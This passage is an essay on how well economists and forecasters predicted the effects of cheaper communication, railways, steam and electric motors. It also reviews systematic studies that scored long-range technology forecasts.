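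Krugman was right about conversation, but he counted only an existing use, just as the experts of the 1940s counted only the calculations scientists already did. People later used the internet to look things up, shop, and watch repair videos. Even on his assumption, conversations would have grown in proportion to the number of users, and billions of people were not yet online.

When the quotation resurfaced in 2013, Krugman told Business Insider that it came from a playful magazine piece written as if from 2098. Snopes established that it came instead from the *Red Herring* article, and reports that he later admitted he was trying to be provocative and "got it wrong". In a 2014 interview, which Econlib transcribes in part, he said he had greatly underestimated the economic impact of information technology.

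The American productivity figures fit his view a little better. He forecast a sharp fall in productivity in 1998, but output per hour instead grew at nearly 3 per cent a year until 2004. Over the following fifteen years, however, it grew at only about half that rate, so the figures showed less sign of the internet's effect than enthusiasts had promised.

### Smaller firms and equal prices

Thomas Malone, Joanne Yates and Robert Benjamin made a more precise forecast in "Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies" (1987). A company that needs a part can make it or buy it. Outside suppliers are often cheaper because they specialise, but buying from them takes more coordination, because the company has to find them, compare offers, write contracts and check deliveries. Malone and colleagues argued that computers would make this coordination cheaper, so companies would buy more and make less.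 Economists have since applied the same argument to AI agents.

Suppose a part costs $100 to make in-house plus $5 to coordinate, or $92 to buy plus $15 to coordinate. The company makes it, because $105 is less than $107. If information technology halves both coordination costs, making the part costs $102.50 and buying it costs $99.50, so the company switches. If in-house coordination costs still halve but the cost of coordinating with suppliers falls only to $11, buying costs $103 and the company keeps making the part. The forecast holds only if the cost of using a market falls far enough relative to the cost of running a firm, and cheap communication reduces both.

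The early evidence favoured Malone and colleagues. A 1994 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Malone and two colleagues found that firms became smaller in industries that invested in computers, with the strongest effect after two or three years. Companies outsourced a great deal of work in the following decades, but big companies also learned to run thousands of shops or warehouses from one headquarters. Firms with at least 500 workers employed less than half of the American private-sector workforce in the late 1980s and more than half by the 2010s. Cairncross's book had a similar problem. *The big picture*, Layard's (1999) review of it, lists more small companies among the book's bold predictions.

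Many economists in the 1990s also expected easier search to equalise online prices, because a shopper who could compare every seller in a minute would have no reason to pay more than the lowest price for the same product. Brynjolfsson and Michael Smith tested this on books and CDs in the late 1990s. Online prices were 9 to 16 per cent lower than in physical shops, as expected, but they still differed between online sellers by an average of 33 per cent for books and 25 per cent for CDs. Michael Baye, John Morgan and Patrick Scholten then examined four million daily prices on a comparison site for electronics. The gap between the two lowest prices averaged 23 per cent when two sellers listed a product and 3.5 per cent when 17 did.

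The forecast did come true on the coast of Kerala in southern India. Robert Jensen studied fishermen there who got mobile phones between 1997 and 2001 and began calling ahead to find which market had the highest price for the day's catch. Price differences between markets nearly vanished, and fishermen stopped throwing away unsold fish.

Online retailers have more room to respond to easy price comparison than a fisherman, whose sardines are much like any others of the same size and have to be sold that day. Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison studied sellers of computer memory on a price-comparison site, where a small price cut brought in many more customers. Sellers advertised a poor product at a very low price, then steered visitors to a better one with a higher margin. Some also hid part of the price in shipping fees. Easier search gave sellers a reason to make searching harder, and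 a forecaster who assumed sellers would not change their behaviour would have missed that.

### One price or five?

Gans, Agrawal and Goldfarb wrote in 2016 that economists had read the internet correctly, but they did not name any economist or quote a forecast from the time. Their claim is fair for the general direction of the internet's effects. They also credited economists with not believing the hype of 1995, but some sceptics, such as Krugman, were wrong too. In Digitopoly's *Can economists forecast technological progress?* (2014), Gans had called Krugman's forecasts about the internet and computing jobs "wrong and very wrong".

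*Information Rules* (1998) is better evidence for the 2016 claim. In it, the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian told managers that the internet had changed technology but not the laws of economics. Much of their advice has held up well, but it relied heavily on network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people join, and on switching costs, which discourage customers from moving to a rival. Neither follows from a fall in the price of communication alone.

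In 2019 Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker reviewed two decades of research in "Digital Economics". They organised it around five costs that digital technology reduces:

- **Search:** finding information, products and people.
- **Replication:** making another copy of something digital.
- **Transportation:** moving information from one place to another.
- **Tracking:** recording what a particular person does.
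- **Verification:** checking who somebody is and whether they are reliable.

They needed five costs because each affects different people in different ways. Cheap transportation lets a record company sell a song anywhere without pressing a disc. Cheap replication lets its customers give the song away, and American record companies' revenue fell by more than half between 1999 and 2014. A forecaster who treated both as "cheap communication" could not have predicted whether the company would gain or lose. Cheap tracking makes targeted advertising possible and gives people a reason to pay for privacy. Cheap verification helps explain the eBay result.

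Separating the five costs explains the effects better but makes them harder to forecast. Each cost has its own elasticity, substitutes and complements, and the effects can cancel out. A fall in even one cost can have opposite effects. Cheaper search helps readers find an obscure novel, but it also helps everyone find the same bestseller. An economist can usually explain either result afterwards by choosing among the five costs.

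A forecaster could have predicted part of the platform business from lower search and verification costs, since companies such as Amazon and Uber match strangers and vouch for them. Many commentators in the 1990s expected the internet to remove middlemen, though Grossman predicted new ones. Cairncross expected industries where networks matter to become concentrated, and she also saw that people would need filters for the flood of information. Her point about filters follows from the cheap-input approach, because abundant information makes the attention needed to read it more valuable, as Herbert Simon had pointed out in 1971.

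That reasoning lets a forecaster predict advertising and search engines. It doesn't let them predict a company whose software selects posts for each user to keep that user scrolling, with most of the posts written by other users for free. A fall in the cost of communication explains why there are so many posts, but not why a company ranks them or how the ranking affects people.

A fall in the price of communication also doesn't show whether people are better off. In 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would want to give up TikTok for four weeks. The students wanted an average of about $59 if other students kept using it, but would have paid an average of about $28 to have everyone at their university, including themselves, leave together. Many students used TikTok mainly because the others did, which weakens the usual economic inference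 that people value a cheap product they use heavily.

### The four tests

| Forecast | Direction | Size | Timing | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few Britons will want telephones (Preece, 1879) | Wrong in the end | Far too small | Roughly right for decades | Missed conversation and the growing value of the network |
| Radio for private messages where wires cannot run (Marconi) | Right | Far too small | Good until about 1920 | Missed broadcasting |
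| The death of distance (Cairncross, 1997) | Right for ideas and online sales, wrong for most trade in goods | Too large | Home working about two decades late | Foresaw filters and concentration, missed the pull of clusters |
| No more than a fax machine (Krugman, 1998) | Wrong | Far too small | Wrong | Counted only people talking to each other |
| Work moves from firms to markets (Malone and colleagues, 1987) | Mixed | Unclear | Outsourcing grew in the 1990s | Missed how much large firms would gain |
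| Online prices converge (1990s) | Right that prices would fall | Large gaps remained | Did not arrive within a decade | Missed sellers making search harder |

Of the forecasters here, Cairncross has the best record and relied least on price alone. In 1997 she compared the internet with the car in 1910, when the machinery existed but few could have foreseen the suburb, the out-of-town superstore or the school run.

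Communication also shows a limit of the framing that arithmetic did not, because major changes came after the price had almost no further to fall. By about 2000, an email cost next to nothing for anyone with a connection, but social media, the smartphone and the hybrid working week all came later. Cheaper phones and mobile data did bring billions more people online, as the framing implies. But Grossman recalls that almost everyone missed how far mobile phones would take over. She thinks this was because people who had first gone online with a big monitor and a real keyboard found them hard to give up.

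## Do cost savings measure what railways, steam and electricity did?

In 1960 most historians believed that the United States could not have grown rich without railways. Robert Fogel, then a young economic historian, believed it too and set out to measure how much railways had mattered. He needed a way to turn a cheaper input into a share of national income, and he came up with the social saving, the extra cost of doing the same work without a given technology:

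social saving = (old cost per unit − new cost per unit) × quantity carried with the new technology

In the simplest case, a million people pay $8 instead of $10 for something, and society is $2 million better off (Leunig 2010, *Social savings*).

Savings on freight take more steps to calculate, because goods change vehicles on the way. The lecture *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments* (Hornbeck 2025) lists the rates Fogel used. Moving a ton one mile cost 0.63 cents by rail, 0.49 cents by river and 23.1 cents by wagon, and each transfer from one to another cost 50 cents a ton. Suppose a farming district sends 1,000 tons of wheat to a distant city. With a railway, the wheat goes 10 miles by wagon to a station. Without one, it goes 30 miles by wagon to a river, which follows a longer route to the city.

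| | Wagon | Transfer | Long haul | Total per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the railway | 10 miles, $2.31 | $0.50 | 500 miles by rail, $3.15 | $5.96 |
| Without it | 30 miles, $6.93 | $0.50 | 700 miles by river, $3.43 | $10.86 |

The railway saves $4.90 a ton, or $4,900 in total. Nearly all of that comes from the shorter wagon trip, since shipping by river costs less per mile than shipping by train.

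Fogel meant the figure as an upper limit, because at $10.86 a ton the farmers would ship less wheat. If the elasticity of demand is 1, they would ship about 550 tons, and losing the railway would cost them about $3,600. Fogel later accepted this point and calculated that an elasticity of 1 would lower his own figure for farm freight by 28 per cent.

### The railway dispute

In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), Fogel put the social saving from moving farm products by rail in 1890 at no more than 2.7 per cent of national income. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), a draft of a later article, breaks this down. Long-distance trade from the Midwest to the East and South accounted for only 0.6 per cent, because rivers and canals already served those routes. The other 2.1 per cent came from getting crops from farms to the nearest big market. Most of that was the rent on land more than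 40 miles from a waterway, which Fogel assumed farmers would have abandoned without railways.

He put the limit for all freight at 4.7 per cent. Lance Davis wrote in a review of the book that this meant Americans without railways would not have reached their income of 1 January 1890 until 31 March that year.

The estimated savings from railways depend heavily on what would have replaced them. Fogel calculated that if wagons had been the only alternative, railways would have been worth more than a third of national income. He also designed 37 canals, totalling 5,000 miles, that engineers could have dug if nobody had built railways. Careful researchers using the same method still disagreed, and Albert Fishlow's estimate for 1890 was about twice Fogel's.

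In 1969 the economic historian Paul David objected that the social saving covers only the freight bill. Cheap transport lets a factory sell to a whole continent, and if its costs fall as it grows, its customers gain in ways the freight bill doesn't include. David thought the true benefit might be ten times the social saving, but gave no examples of such industries. Leunig gives the example of Sears, which had a 786-page mail-order catalogue by 1897 and could hardly have operated by canal. Later estimates of such effects were far below David's figure. Crafts (2004), in *Social Savings as a Measure of The Contribution of a New Technology*, reports that allowing for firms with some power over their prices adds about 10 per cent in 1990s Britain, and that simulations with gains from clustering add as much as 50 per cent.

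Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck returned to the question with digitised maps. Simply comparing counties that had railways with counties that didn't would be misleading, because a new line in one county also changes business in the others. In the published article, Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, they instead calculated each county's "market access". In simplified form, this is

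market access of county c = sum over every other county d of (population of d ÷ (cost of shipping from c to d)^θ)

where θ measures how strongly shipping costs hold trade back, much as it did for distance in the gravity equation. A new line in Ohio can therefore raise market access in Iowa. They estimated how farmland prices responded when market access rose, and then removed every railway from the map of 1890. Farmland lost 60 per cent of its value, equivalent to 3.2 per cent of national income a year.

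That is slightly more than Fogel's supposed maximum, but still small. The estimate could not have been very large, because income from all American farmland was only a little over 5 per cent of national income.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, turned to manufacturing and dropped the assumption, made by both Fogel and Donaldson and Hornbeck, that markets are efficient. In an efficient market, a firm expands until its last dollar of inputs produces a dollar's worth of goods, so further expansion adds nothing to national income beyond its cost. In the manufacturing census, however, the average county's manufacturers spent only about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of revenue. Hornbeck and Rotemberg infer that firms were too small, perhaps because they couldn't borrow or because they kept prices high. Suppose a workshop turns $80 of inputs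 into $100 of goods, and a new railway lets it grow by half. It uses $40 more of inputs and makes $50 more of goods. The extra $10 is a gain to the country that doesn't appear in the freight bill or the price of land.

Holding the American population fixed, they estimate that national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5 per cent lower without railways. Adding Fogel's 2.7 per cent for the transport itself brings the total to 8.2 per cent, about three times his figure. If they instead assume that fewer people would have migrated to a poorer country, the loss rises to 26.7 per cent. Fogel's extra canals would have prevented only about an eighth of that loss.

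The second figure has become the headline, but it comes from a scenario in which the United States has 66 per cent fewer people, and the missing people would presumably have been working somewhere else. It therefore measures the railways' effect on the size of the American economy more than their effect on the people who would have lived there anyway. With a population a third smaller, the loss is 14 per cent. The result also depends on the gap between the value of goods and the cost of inputs. With no gap, the extra loss would be zero. Hornbeck and Rotemberg assume that farming had the same gaps as manufacturing. If only manufacturing had them, the loss falls from 26.7 per cent to 16.5.

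Even the smaller figures undermine Fogel's claim to have found an upper limit. Fogel assumed that people would ship the same quantity at any price, and thought this made his estimate as large as possible. But Rotemberg points out in *Railroads and the Rise of American Manufacturing* that when firms are too small, more elastic demand for transport makes the gain larger, because cheap freight then leads firms to expand more.

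### Why a cost saving can equal the gain in income

Economists had good reasons to expect Fogel's method to work. Charles Hulten proved the general result in 1978, and economists have since applied it to AI. It takes four steps, here with made-up numbers:

1. A country spends 5 per cent of its national income on freight, and railways learn to carry the same freight with 10 per cent fewer workers, wagons and tons of coal.
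2. This frees resources worth 0.5 per cent of national income.
3. Other industries put those resources to work. In efficient markets a resource earns what it adds to output, so resources that cost 0.5 per cent of national income produce about that much.
4. People also rearrange things, for example by shipping more or moving a factory. If the change is small, this adds almost nothing, because everyone had already made every switch that paid.

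So, for a small change in an efficient economy,

growth in national income ≈ (spending on the input ÷ national income) × growth in the input's productivity

Spending here includes what firms pay each other, so the shares of all industries add up to more than 100 per cent, and to 160 per cent in Hornbeck and Rotemberg's counties. Crafts shows that the social saving, as a share of national income, is the same calculation. Dividing the saving by spending on rail gives the proportional fall in cost, which is the productivity gain if the prices of labour and fuel stay the same. Multiplying that gain by rail's share of national income gives the social saving as a share of national income.

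Hornbeck and Rotemberg's study shows that when markets are not efficient, a resource can add more to output than it earns, so moving it can change total output. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi's "The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks" (2019) keeps markets efficient but drops the other condition, that the change is small. When an input's price falls a long way, its share of spending changes too, so a calculation that uses the starting share goes wrong. Whether the share rises or falls depends on how easily other inputs can replace that input.

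The table below shows this calculation for a made-up economy that spends 10 per cent of its income on one input, whose cost then changes tenfold.

| How easily other inputs can replace it | Output if it becomes ten times cheaper | Output if it becomes ten times dearer |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | up 10% | down 47% |
| Just enough to keep its share of spending at 10% | up 26% | down 21% |
| Easily (elasticity of substitution 2) | up 90% | down 9% |

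The middle row shows the result of applying Hulten's formula repeatedly with the same share. When nothing can replace the input, its share shrinks towards 1 per cent as it gets cheaper, and there is soon little left to save. When buyers can easily switch to it, its share grows to more than half, and each further fall in cost is worth more than the last. Baqaee and Farhi's main historical example is a loss, the damage that the 1970s oil shocks did to world output. Allowing for how hard oil was to replace almost triples the estimated damage.

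A forecaster who knows today's spending on an input and how far its price will fall therefore still lacks the number needed to choose between 10 per cent and 90 per cent. Forecasters had the same problem with computers.

### Steam, eighty years late

In 1978 Nick von Tunzelmann applied the social saving to steam engines. According to Leunig, he estimated that all the steam engines in Britain in 1800 saved about 0.2 per cent of national income, and that James Watt's improvements saved about half of that. A later study using the same method put the saving from England's toll roads in 1815 at 1.65 per cent or more. Leunig doubts that toll roads mattered eight times as much as steam, but the steam figure is plausible for 1800, because Britain then had only 35,000 horsepower of steam and more than three times as much water power.

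Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam added each year to the growth of output per worker in Britain over the next century, counting both better engines and the money invested in them.

| Period | Growth from steam, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |

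The peak came 80 to 100 years after Watt's 1769 patent. Early engines burned too much coal. Engines before Watt's used about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour, his used 12.5, and the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century used 5. Steam did not catch up with water as a source of power in Britain until about 1830.

Past prices would have misled forecasters in both 1800 and 1830. In a Lancashire textile mill, a horsepower of steam cost £20.40 a year in 1800, down from £33.50 in 1760. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected much cheaper power by 1830, but the cost was still £20.40. Anyone who then concluded that steam had stopped improving would have missed the fall to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910.

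A correct price forecast would not have been enough either. Of the 0.41 points in 1850–70, railways contributed 0.26 and steamships 0.03, and neither was in commercial service in 1800. Stationary engines, the only kind von Tunzelmann could count, contributed 0.12. Railways also did more than make existing journeys cheaper. Crafts notes in his paper on social savings that passengers often paid more for the train than they would have for the alternative, because it was faster. The price of those journeys rose, so a forecaster looking for a cheaper input would not have found one.

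Economists call steam, electricity and computing general-purpose technologies because they are used across the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Hulten's formula helps explain why such technologies start slowly. A new input accounts for a tiny share of spending, so even a rapid gain in its productivity adds little to national income. The formula leaves out the further inventions, which for steam included the railway.

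### Electric motors and the rebuilt factory

In a factory of the 1880s, one steam engine turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. The whole system turned even when only one machine was working. Machines that needed the most power stood nearest the engine, regardless of the order of the work, and owners built factories with several floors to keep the shafts short.

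The first factory owners to electrify usually replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Later they gave a motor to each group of machines, and eventually to each machine. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, follows this change in American manufacturing from 1880 to 1930. Electric drive reduced the energy needed to run machinery, but he considers the increase in output from each unit of capital and labour more important.

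By Hulten's formula, the energy saving mattered less because power was a small part of what most factories spent. If power was 3 per cent of costs and motors saved a third of it, total costs fell by 1 per cent. But wires can go anywhere, so once each machine had its own motor, an owner could line the machines up in the order of the work and put them in a light, single-storey building. Cranes could move overhead where the belts had been, and a breakdown no longer stopped the whole plant.

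These gains required a new building, or at least a new layout, and owners had a reason to wait while an old factory still made money. In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), Paul David, the economic historian who had criticised Fogel, traced the delay. The first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share did not reach half until around 1920. Manufacturing productivity then rose sharply in the 1920s, and David linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

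### Could a forecaster have known?

A forecaster in 1900 could have known what electric motors would make possible, because some engineers already did. Francis Crocker, who taught electrical engineering at Columbia University, wrote in 1901 that electric driving often raised a factory's output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers. That is some twenty times the 1 per cent saving on power in the example above. But Crocker learned this from factories that had already changed, and nobody could have worked it out from the price of electricity.

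The date of the big gains from electric motors was harder to forecast, because it depended on how quickly old buildings wore out, how cheap power from central stations became, and how long architects and managers took to learn the new layouts. An economist today could describe the motor more accurately as a fall in the cost of moving power around a building than as cheap energy, but a forecaster still couldn't have worked out from that description that the big gains were twenty years away.

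David did use the history of electricity to look ahead. In the late 1980s economists were puzzled that, as Robert Solow had remarked, computers seemed to be everywhere except in the productivity figures. David replied that electricity had gone through the same phase and that firms would need time to reorganise around computers. About five years later American productivity growth picked up. His forecast did not rely on the price of arithmetic.

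Fogel, von Tunzelmann, Crafts and the others measured effects in retrospect, using recorded quantities, so scoring them as forecasters would be unfair. The first three rows below instead score a hypothetical forecaster who knew how far the cost would fall and predicted only the saving on existing work, and the last row scores David.

| Forecast | Direction | Size | Timing | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
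| Railways will cut the cost of freight | Right | Too small, by a disputed amount | Gives no date | Missed faster travel and the growth of manufacturing |
| Steam will replace water wheels (1800) | Right | Far too small | Missed thirty flat years and the later surge | Missed railways and steamships |
| Motors will cut factories' power bills (1900) | Right | Far too small | Main gains came about twenty years later | Missed the rebuilt factory |
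| Computers will pay off late, as electricity did (David, 1990) | Right | Gave no figure | Gave no date, but the gains soon came | Foresaw that firms would have to reorganise |

The imaginary forecaster's errors of size are unusual in that they are all underestimates. A forecaster in 1800 or 1900 could not look up later quantities as Fogel did, and would have had to multiply the saving by the old quantity, meaning the freight that wagons already carried or the power that mills already used. Fogel's method overstates the gain on existing work because it counts every ton shipped in 1890 as if people would have shipped it without railways. The forecast would leave out most of those tons.

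## What do systematic reviews of old forecasts show?

People remember Preece on the telephone and Krugman on the internet because both were wrong, and forecasts remembered for that reason are a poor sample. Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky collected a book of such mistakes, *The Experts Speak*. If one group of experts were right 90 per cent of the time and another half the time, and each made 2,000 forecasts, the better group would still make 200 mistakes. That is enough for a book, and someone who read only the mistakes couldn't tell which group had made them. Collecting only successes is no better. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, observes that people who believe in long-range forecasting list a few prescient examples, while people who doubt it list a few that failed badly.

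Hindsight also makes the right answer look obvious. In 1876 William Orton, president of the telegraph company Western Union, turned down Bell's telephone patents for $100,000, which was supposedly the worst decision in American business history. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, And No Sight* describes what Orton could see at the time. His company had more than 7,000 offices and carried nearly 20 million messages a year, over four times as many as a decade earlier. It was also unclear whether people would use the telephone for conversation. Bell demonstrated it that summer by reciting Hamlet's soliloquy, and from 1893 a telephone newspaper in Hungary sent news, share prices and concerts to more than 6,000 subscribers.

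### Rating a hundred forecasts at once

A fairer test is to take a whole list of forecasts and rate every item on it. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of eight experts rate them all on a five-point scale:

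1. **Bingo:** a truly remarkable prediction that came true.
2. **Okay:** a good prediction that came true.
3. **Not Yet:** it might still happen but hasn't.
4. **Oops:** just wrong.
5. **What?:** short for "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the eight ratings and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. This cutoff is strict, because seven votes of Okay and one of Not Yet average 2.125. A single Not Yet therefore ruled a forecast out unless another rater gave it a Bingo.

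About 45 of the 100 forecasts passed. About 80 per cent did in computing and communication, and fewer than about half did in the other eight fields. The four best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business, and the four worst-rated included human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Albright's explanation is that the capability of computing and communication equipment was already rising steadily in 1967 and its cost was falling, so forecasters had a trend to extend. This supports the cheap-input framing. But if the nine fields were about equal in size, each held only about eleven forecasts, and changing two verdicts would move a field's score by 18 percentage points. Some forecasts were also easier to fulfil than others, since "pervasive business use of computers" could come true in many ways and months of human hibernation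 in only one.

Kahn and Wiener expected to do far better than 45 per cent. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind the list. They also gave a shorter list of "less likely" innovations, with odds as high as five to one in favour (83 per cent), which implies that they put the main list above that. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, a review for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, concludes that they were hugely overconfident. Kahn and Wiener denied that they were trying to predict "any particular aspect of the future", but Muehlhauser takes this to be about the book's broad scenarios, which seems fair, since the list has "very likely" in its title.

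Open Philanthropy did not rate the hundred forecasts again, because Muehlhauser thought Albright's method reasonable enough that a second rating would add little. It paid the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology for a wider study that included the same book. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) took 769 forecasts from 16 documents and could establish the outcomes of 435. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's time span either side of the predicted date. For a forecast made in 1967 about the year 2000, that means roughly 1990 to 2010.

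On this test, 12 of the 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000* (37.5 per cent) succeeded. The sample was different from Albright's, and under the timing rule an innovation fails if it arrives late or much too early, so the two scores don't closely confirm each other. Both are far below 83 per cent.

Mullins also found that forecasts extending measured trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time, and those relying on expert opinion 16 per cent. This gives Albright only weak support, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, and their low success rate could be due to that report rather than the method. Half of the trend forecasts came from a United Nations projection of urban and rural populations, which has little to do with prices.

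### Does it exist, and does anyone want it?

Another review, with different forecasters and judges, also found that forecasts about computing did better than the rest. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020, some of them from a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to score their accuracy from 0 to 1. The average was 0.76. Forecasts about gathering and processing information averaged 0.87, while those about physical things such as guns, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti suspect that the gap comes from differences in the nature and maturity of the technologies, but they are more cautious than Albright and call the reasons "far from obvious".

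Kott and Perconti's score of 0.76 is high partly because they counted a forecast as right if somebody, anywhere in the world, had built and tested the system, put it on sale or tried it in the field. The system did not have to be widely used. They chose this rule because how widely an army adopts a weapon depends on politics and wars. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, such as "if research succeeds".

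Jeffrey Funk's *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (2017) used a much harsher test, based on sales. Most years since 2001, MIT's magazine *Technology Review* has named ten technologies that its editors expect to profoundly affect the economy and how people live. Funk looked up recent sales, mostly for 2015, of the 40 technologies it picked in 2001 and from 2003 to 2005. Four had passed $10 billion a year: data mining, smart power grids, biometrics and distributed storage. Fourteen had not reached $100 million, and seven had names too vague to look up. The magazine had missed smartphones, cloud computing, social networking, tablets and four other products that passed $10 billion.

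| Review | Forecasts rated | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in the 1990s for 2020 | A working system existed somewhere | 76% |
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | Experts agreed that the innovation had happened | About 45% |
| Mullins | 435, from 16 documents | The event came close to the predicted date | 35% |
| Funk | 40, made in 2001–2005 | Sales above $10 billion a year | 10% |

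The forecasters and subjects differ from row to row, so the table can't show that the tests alone explain the scores. An earlier study by the firm that employed Mullins gave long-range technology forecasts a score of only 14 per cent under the same timing rule. Still, it makes sense that forecasters do better when a working prototype is enough to make a forecast correct than when millions of people have to buy the product.

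Funk blames the magazine's poor score on its reliance on university scientists, who suggested research fields instead of products. Funk argues that the successful products, both those the editors picked and those they missed, became affordable because chips, memory and internet connections were improving fast. Forecasters, in this view, should watch those trends, which is close to the cheap-input framing. But Funk identified the missed products after they had succeeded, and did not count how many failures forecasters would have picked in 2003 by following the same trends. For example, cheaper chips and screens also made 3D television affordable, but few people wanted it.

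Forecasting that something will become cheap is different from forecasting what people will then do. One of the four best-rated forecasts in *The Year 2000* was "inexpensive high-capacity" communication for homes and businesses worldwide. This forecast of a cheap input, made about 30 years ahead, came true, but it did not cover online shopping, social networks or working from home.

Price forecasts are also easier to check in bulk than forecasts of how people will use a technology, because prices have usually been recorded, while nobody has a comparable series for use. Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* reviews a decade of statistical models of how technologies improve. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested several such rules on 62 technologies, taking each past year in turn and forecasting the costs that followed. The most accurate rule was that cost falls by a fixed percentage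 each time total past output doubles.

### Why uses are hard to foresee

Rosenberg argues that much of the uncertainty about an invention remains after engineers have shown that it works. The laser is his main example. Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for the research behind it, recalled that patent lawyers at Bell Labs at first refused to file for a patent because light waves "had never been of any importance to communications". In 1966 the best telephone cable across the Atlantic carried 138 conversations at once. The first one to use lasers and glass fibre, in 1988, could carry 40,000.

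Rosenberg gives several reasons why mistakes like this are so common, and three of them bear directly on reasoning from prices.

New inventions usually start out primitive, and people judge them by their current version. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences rejected the gas turbine for aircraft because it expected one to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with just over one for a piston engine. Within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. A good trend line can help forecasters avoid this mistake, but new inventions don't have one yet.

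An invention may also need another one that doesn't exist. The glass fibre of the early 1960s was no use for telephone calls, so the patent lawyers would have had to foresee better fibre as well as better lasers. According to Rosenberg, even an excellent book on the telecommunications industry published in 1981 did not discuss fibre optics. Under the cheap-input framing, a forecaster should look for complements, but it is hard to list one that nobody has made.

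Forecasters who reason from prices start with a job that people already pay for and ask what happens when it costs less. But some inventions have no predecessor to replace. The laser came out of pure research, based on physics that Einstein worked out in 1916. It wasn't an obvious substitute for anything, so forecasters had no earlier price to start from.

Rosenberg's example is less clear-cut than it seems, though. Seven years after the first working laser, Kahn and Wiener listed lasers for sensing, measuring, communication, cutting and welding, and Albright's panel put that forecast among the best four of the hundred. Kahn and Wiener also suggested using lasers and "light pipes" for cheap communication, the use that the lawyers had dismissed. They did not mention playing music or printing documents, but they foresaw many of the laser's later uses. So the uses of an invention may become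 much easier to foresee once laboratories start experimenting with it.

Rosenberg concedes that his evidence is "anecdotal" but defends it by saying he chose many of the century's most important innovations. In a comment printed with the paper, the economist Luc Soete asked whether historians take an interest in certain innovations because their effects were surprising, which would make surprise look more common than it is. He also doubted that uncertainty is the same for all technologies, since the search for a new drug is often trial and error while the next generation of chips follows a fairly straight engineering path. Albright's figures are consistent with Soete's view that uncertainty varies between technologies.

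People can also misjudge the effects of a technology whose main use is obvious. Nearly everyone, including both supporters and opponents of the railway, expected it to replace horses. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko points out in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* that the number of horses in Britain did not peak until 1905, because goods and passengers had to get to the station. Horses were therefore a complement to cheap rail transport rather than a substitute for it.

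### Who foresaw what people would do with the telephone?

Ithiel de Sola Pool came closest to a systematic test of forecasts of how a technology would be used. For an essay published in 1977 and a book in 1983, he and his colleagues compared forecasts about the telephone made between 1876 and the Second World War with what happened. Some groups did much worse than others. For instance, journalists and reformers predicted that the telephone would defeat crime, but the developers of the telephone system and experts in law enforcement did not expect it to.

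The best forecasters were people in the telephone business, above all Bell and Theodore Vail, who later ran AT&T. Bell titled his 1876 patent "Improvements in Telegraphy", and in 1878 a typical telephone line still joined just two places. That year he wrote to investors in London describing wires that would run from houses, shops and factories to a central office, where an operator could connect any two of them. He expected further lines to join the cities.

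Pool attributed their success to technical knowledge and market analysis. They knew what the equipment could do, and because they had to sell it, they also asked who would pay for which service, and how much. Price is part of that reasoning, but the forecaster also needs to have a particular customer and service in mind. The same habit may explain why David Sarnoff, later the head of the broadcasting company RCA, was the one person in Rosenberg's account of radio who foresaw how it would be used. He imagined news and music in every household, while Marconi was thinking of private messages.

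Bell and Vail had an advantage over outside forecasters because they were building the system they described, so their forecasts were partly plans. Pool also studied only one invention, already known to have succeeded, and promoters of failed inventions probably wrote equally vivid letters to investors. Pool acknowledged that looking backwards is difficult too, calling "aftcasts almost as hard as forecasts".

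### How few reviews test forecasts of use

Muehlhauser looked for studies that had rated large sets of long-range forecasts and found only a few, most of which rated whether a technology had arrived. About four other sources come closer to testing forecasts of use, and each uses a different measure. Kott and Perconti mention TechCast, a long-running project that forecasts the year when 30 per cent of potential users in industrialised countries will have adopted a technology, and a set of 18 scenarios for mental health care, written in 1981, of which 13 proved right 30 years later. The others are Funk's sales figures and Pool's work on the telephone.

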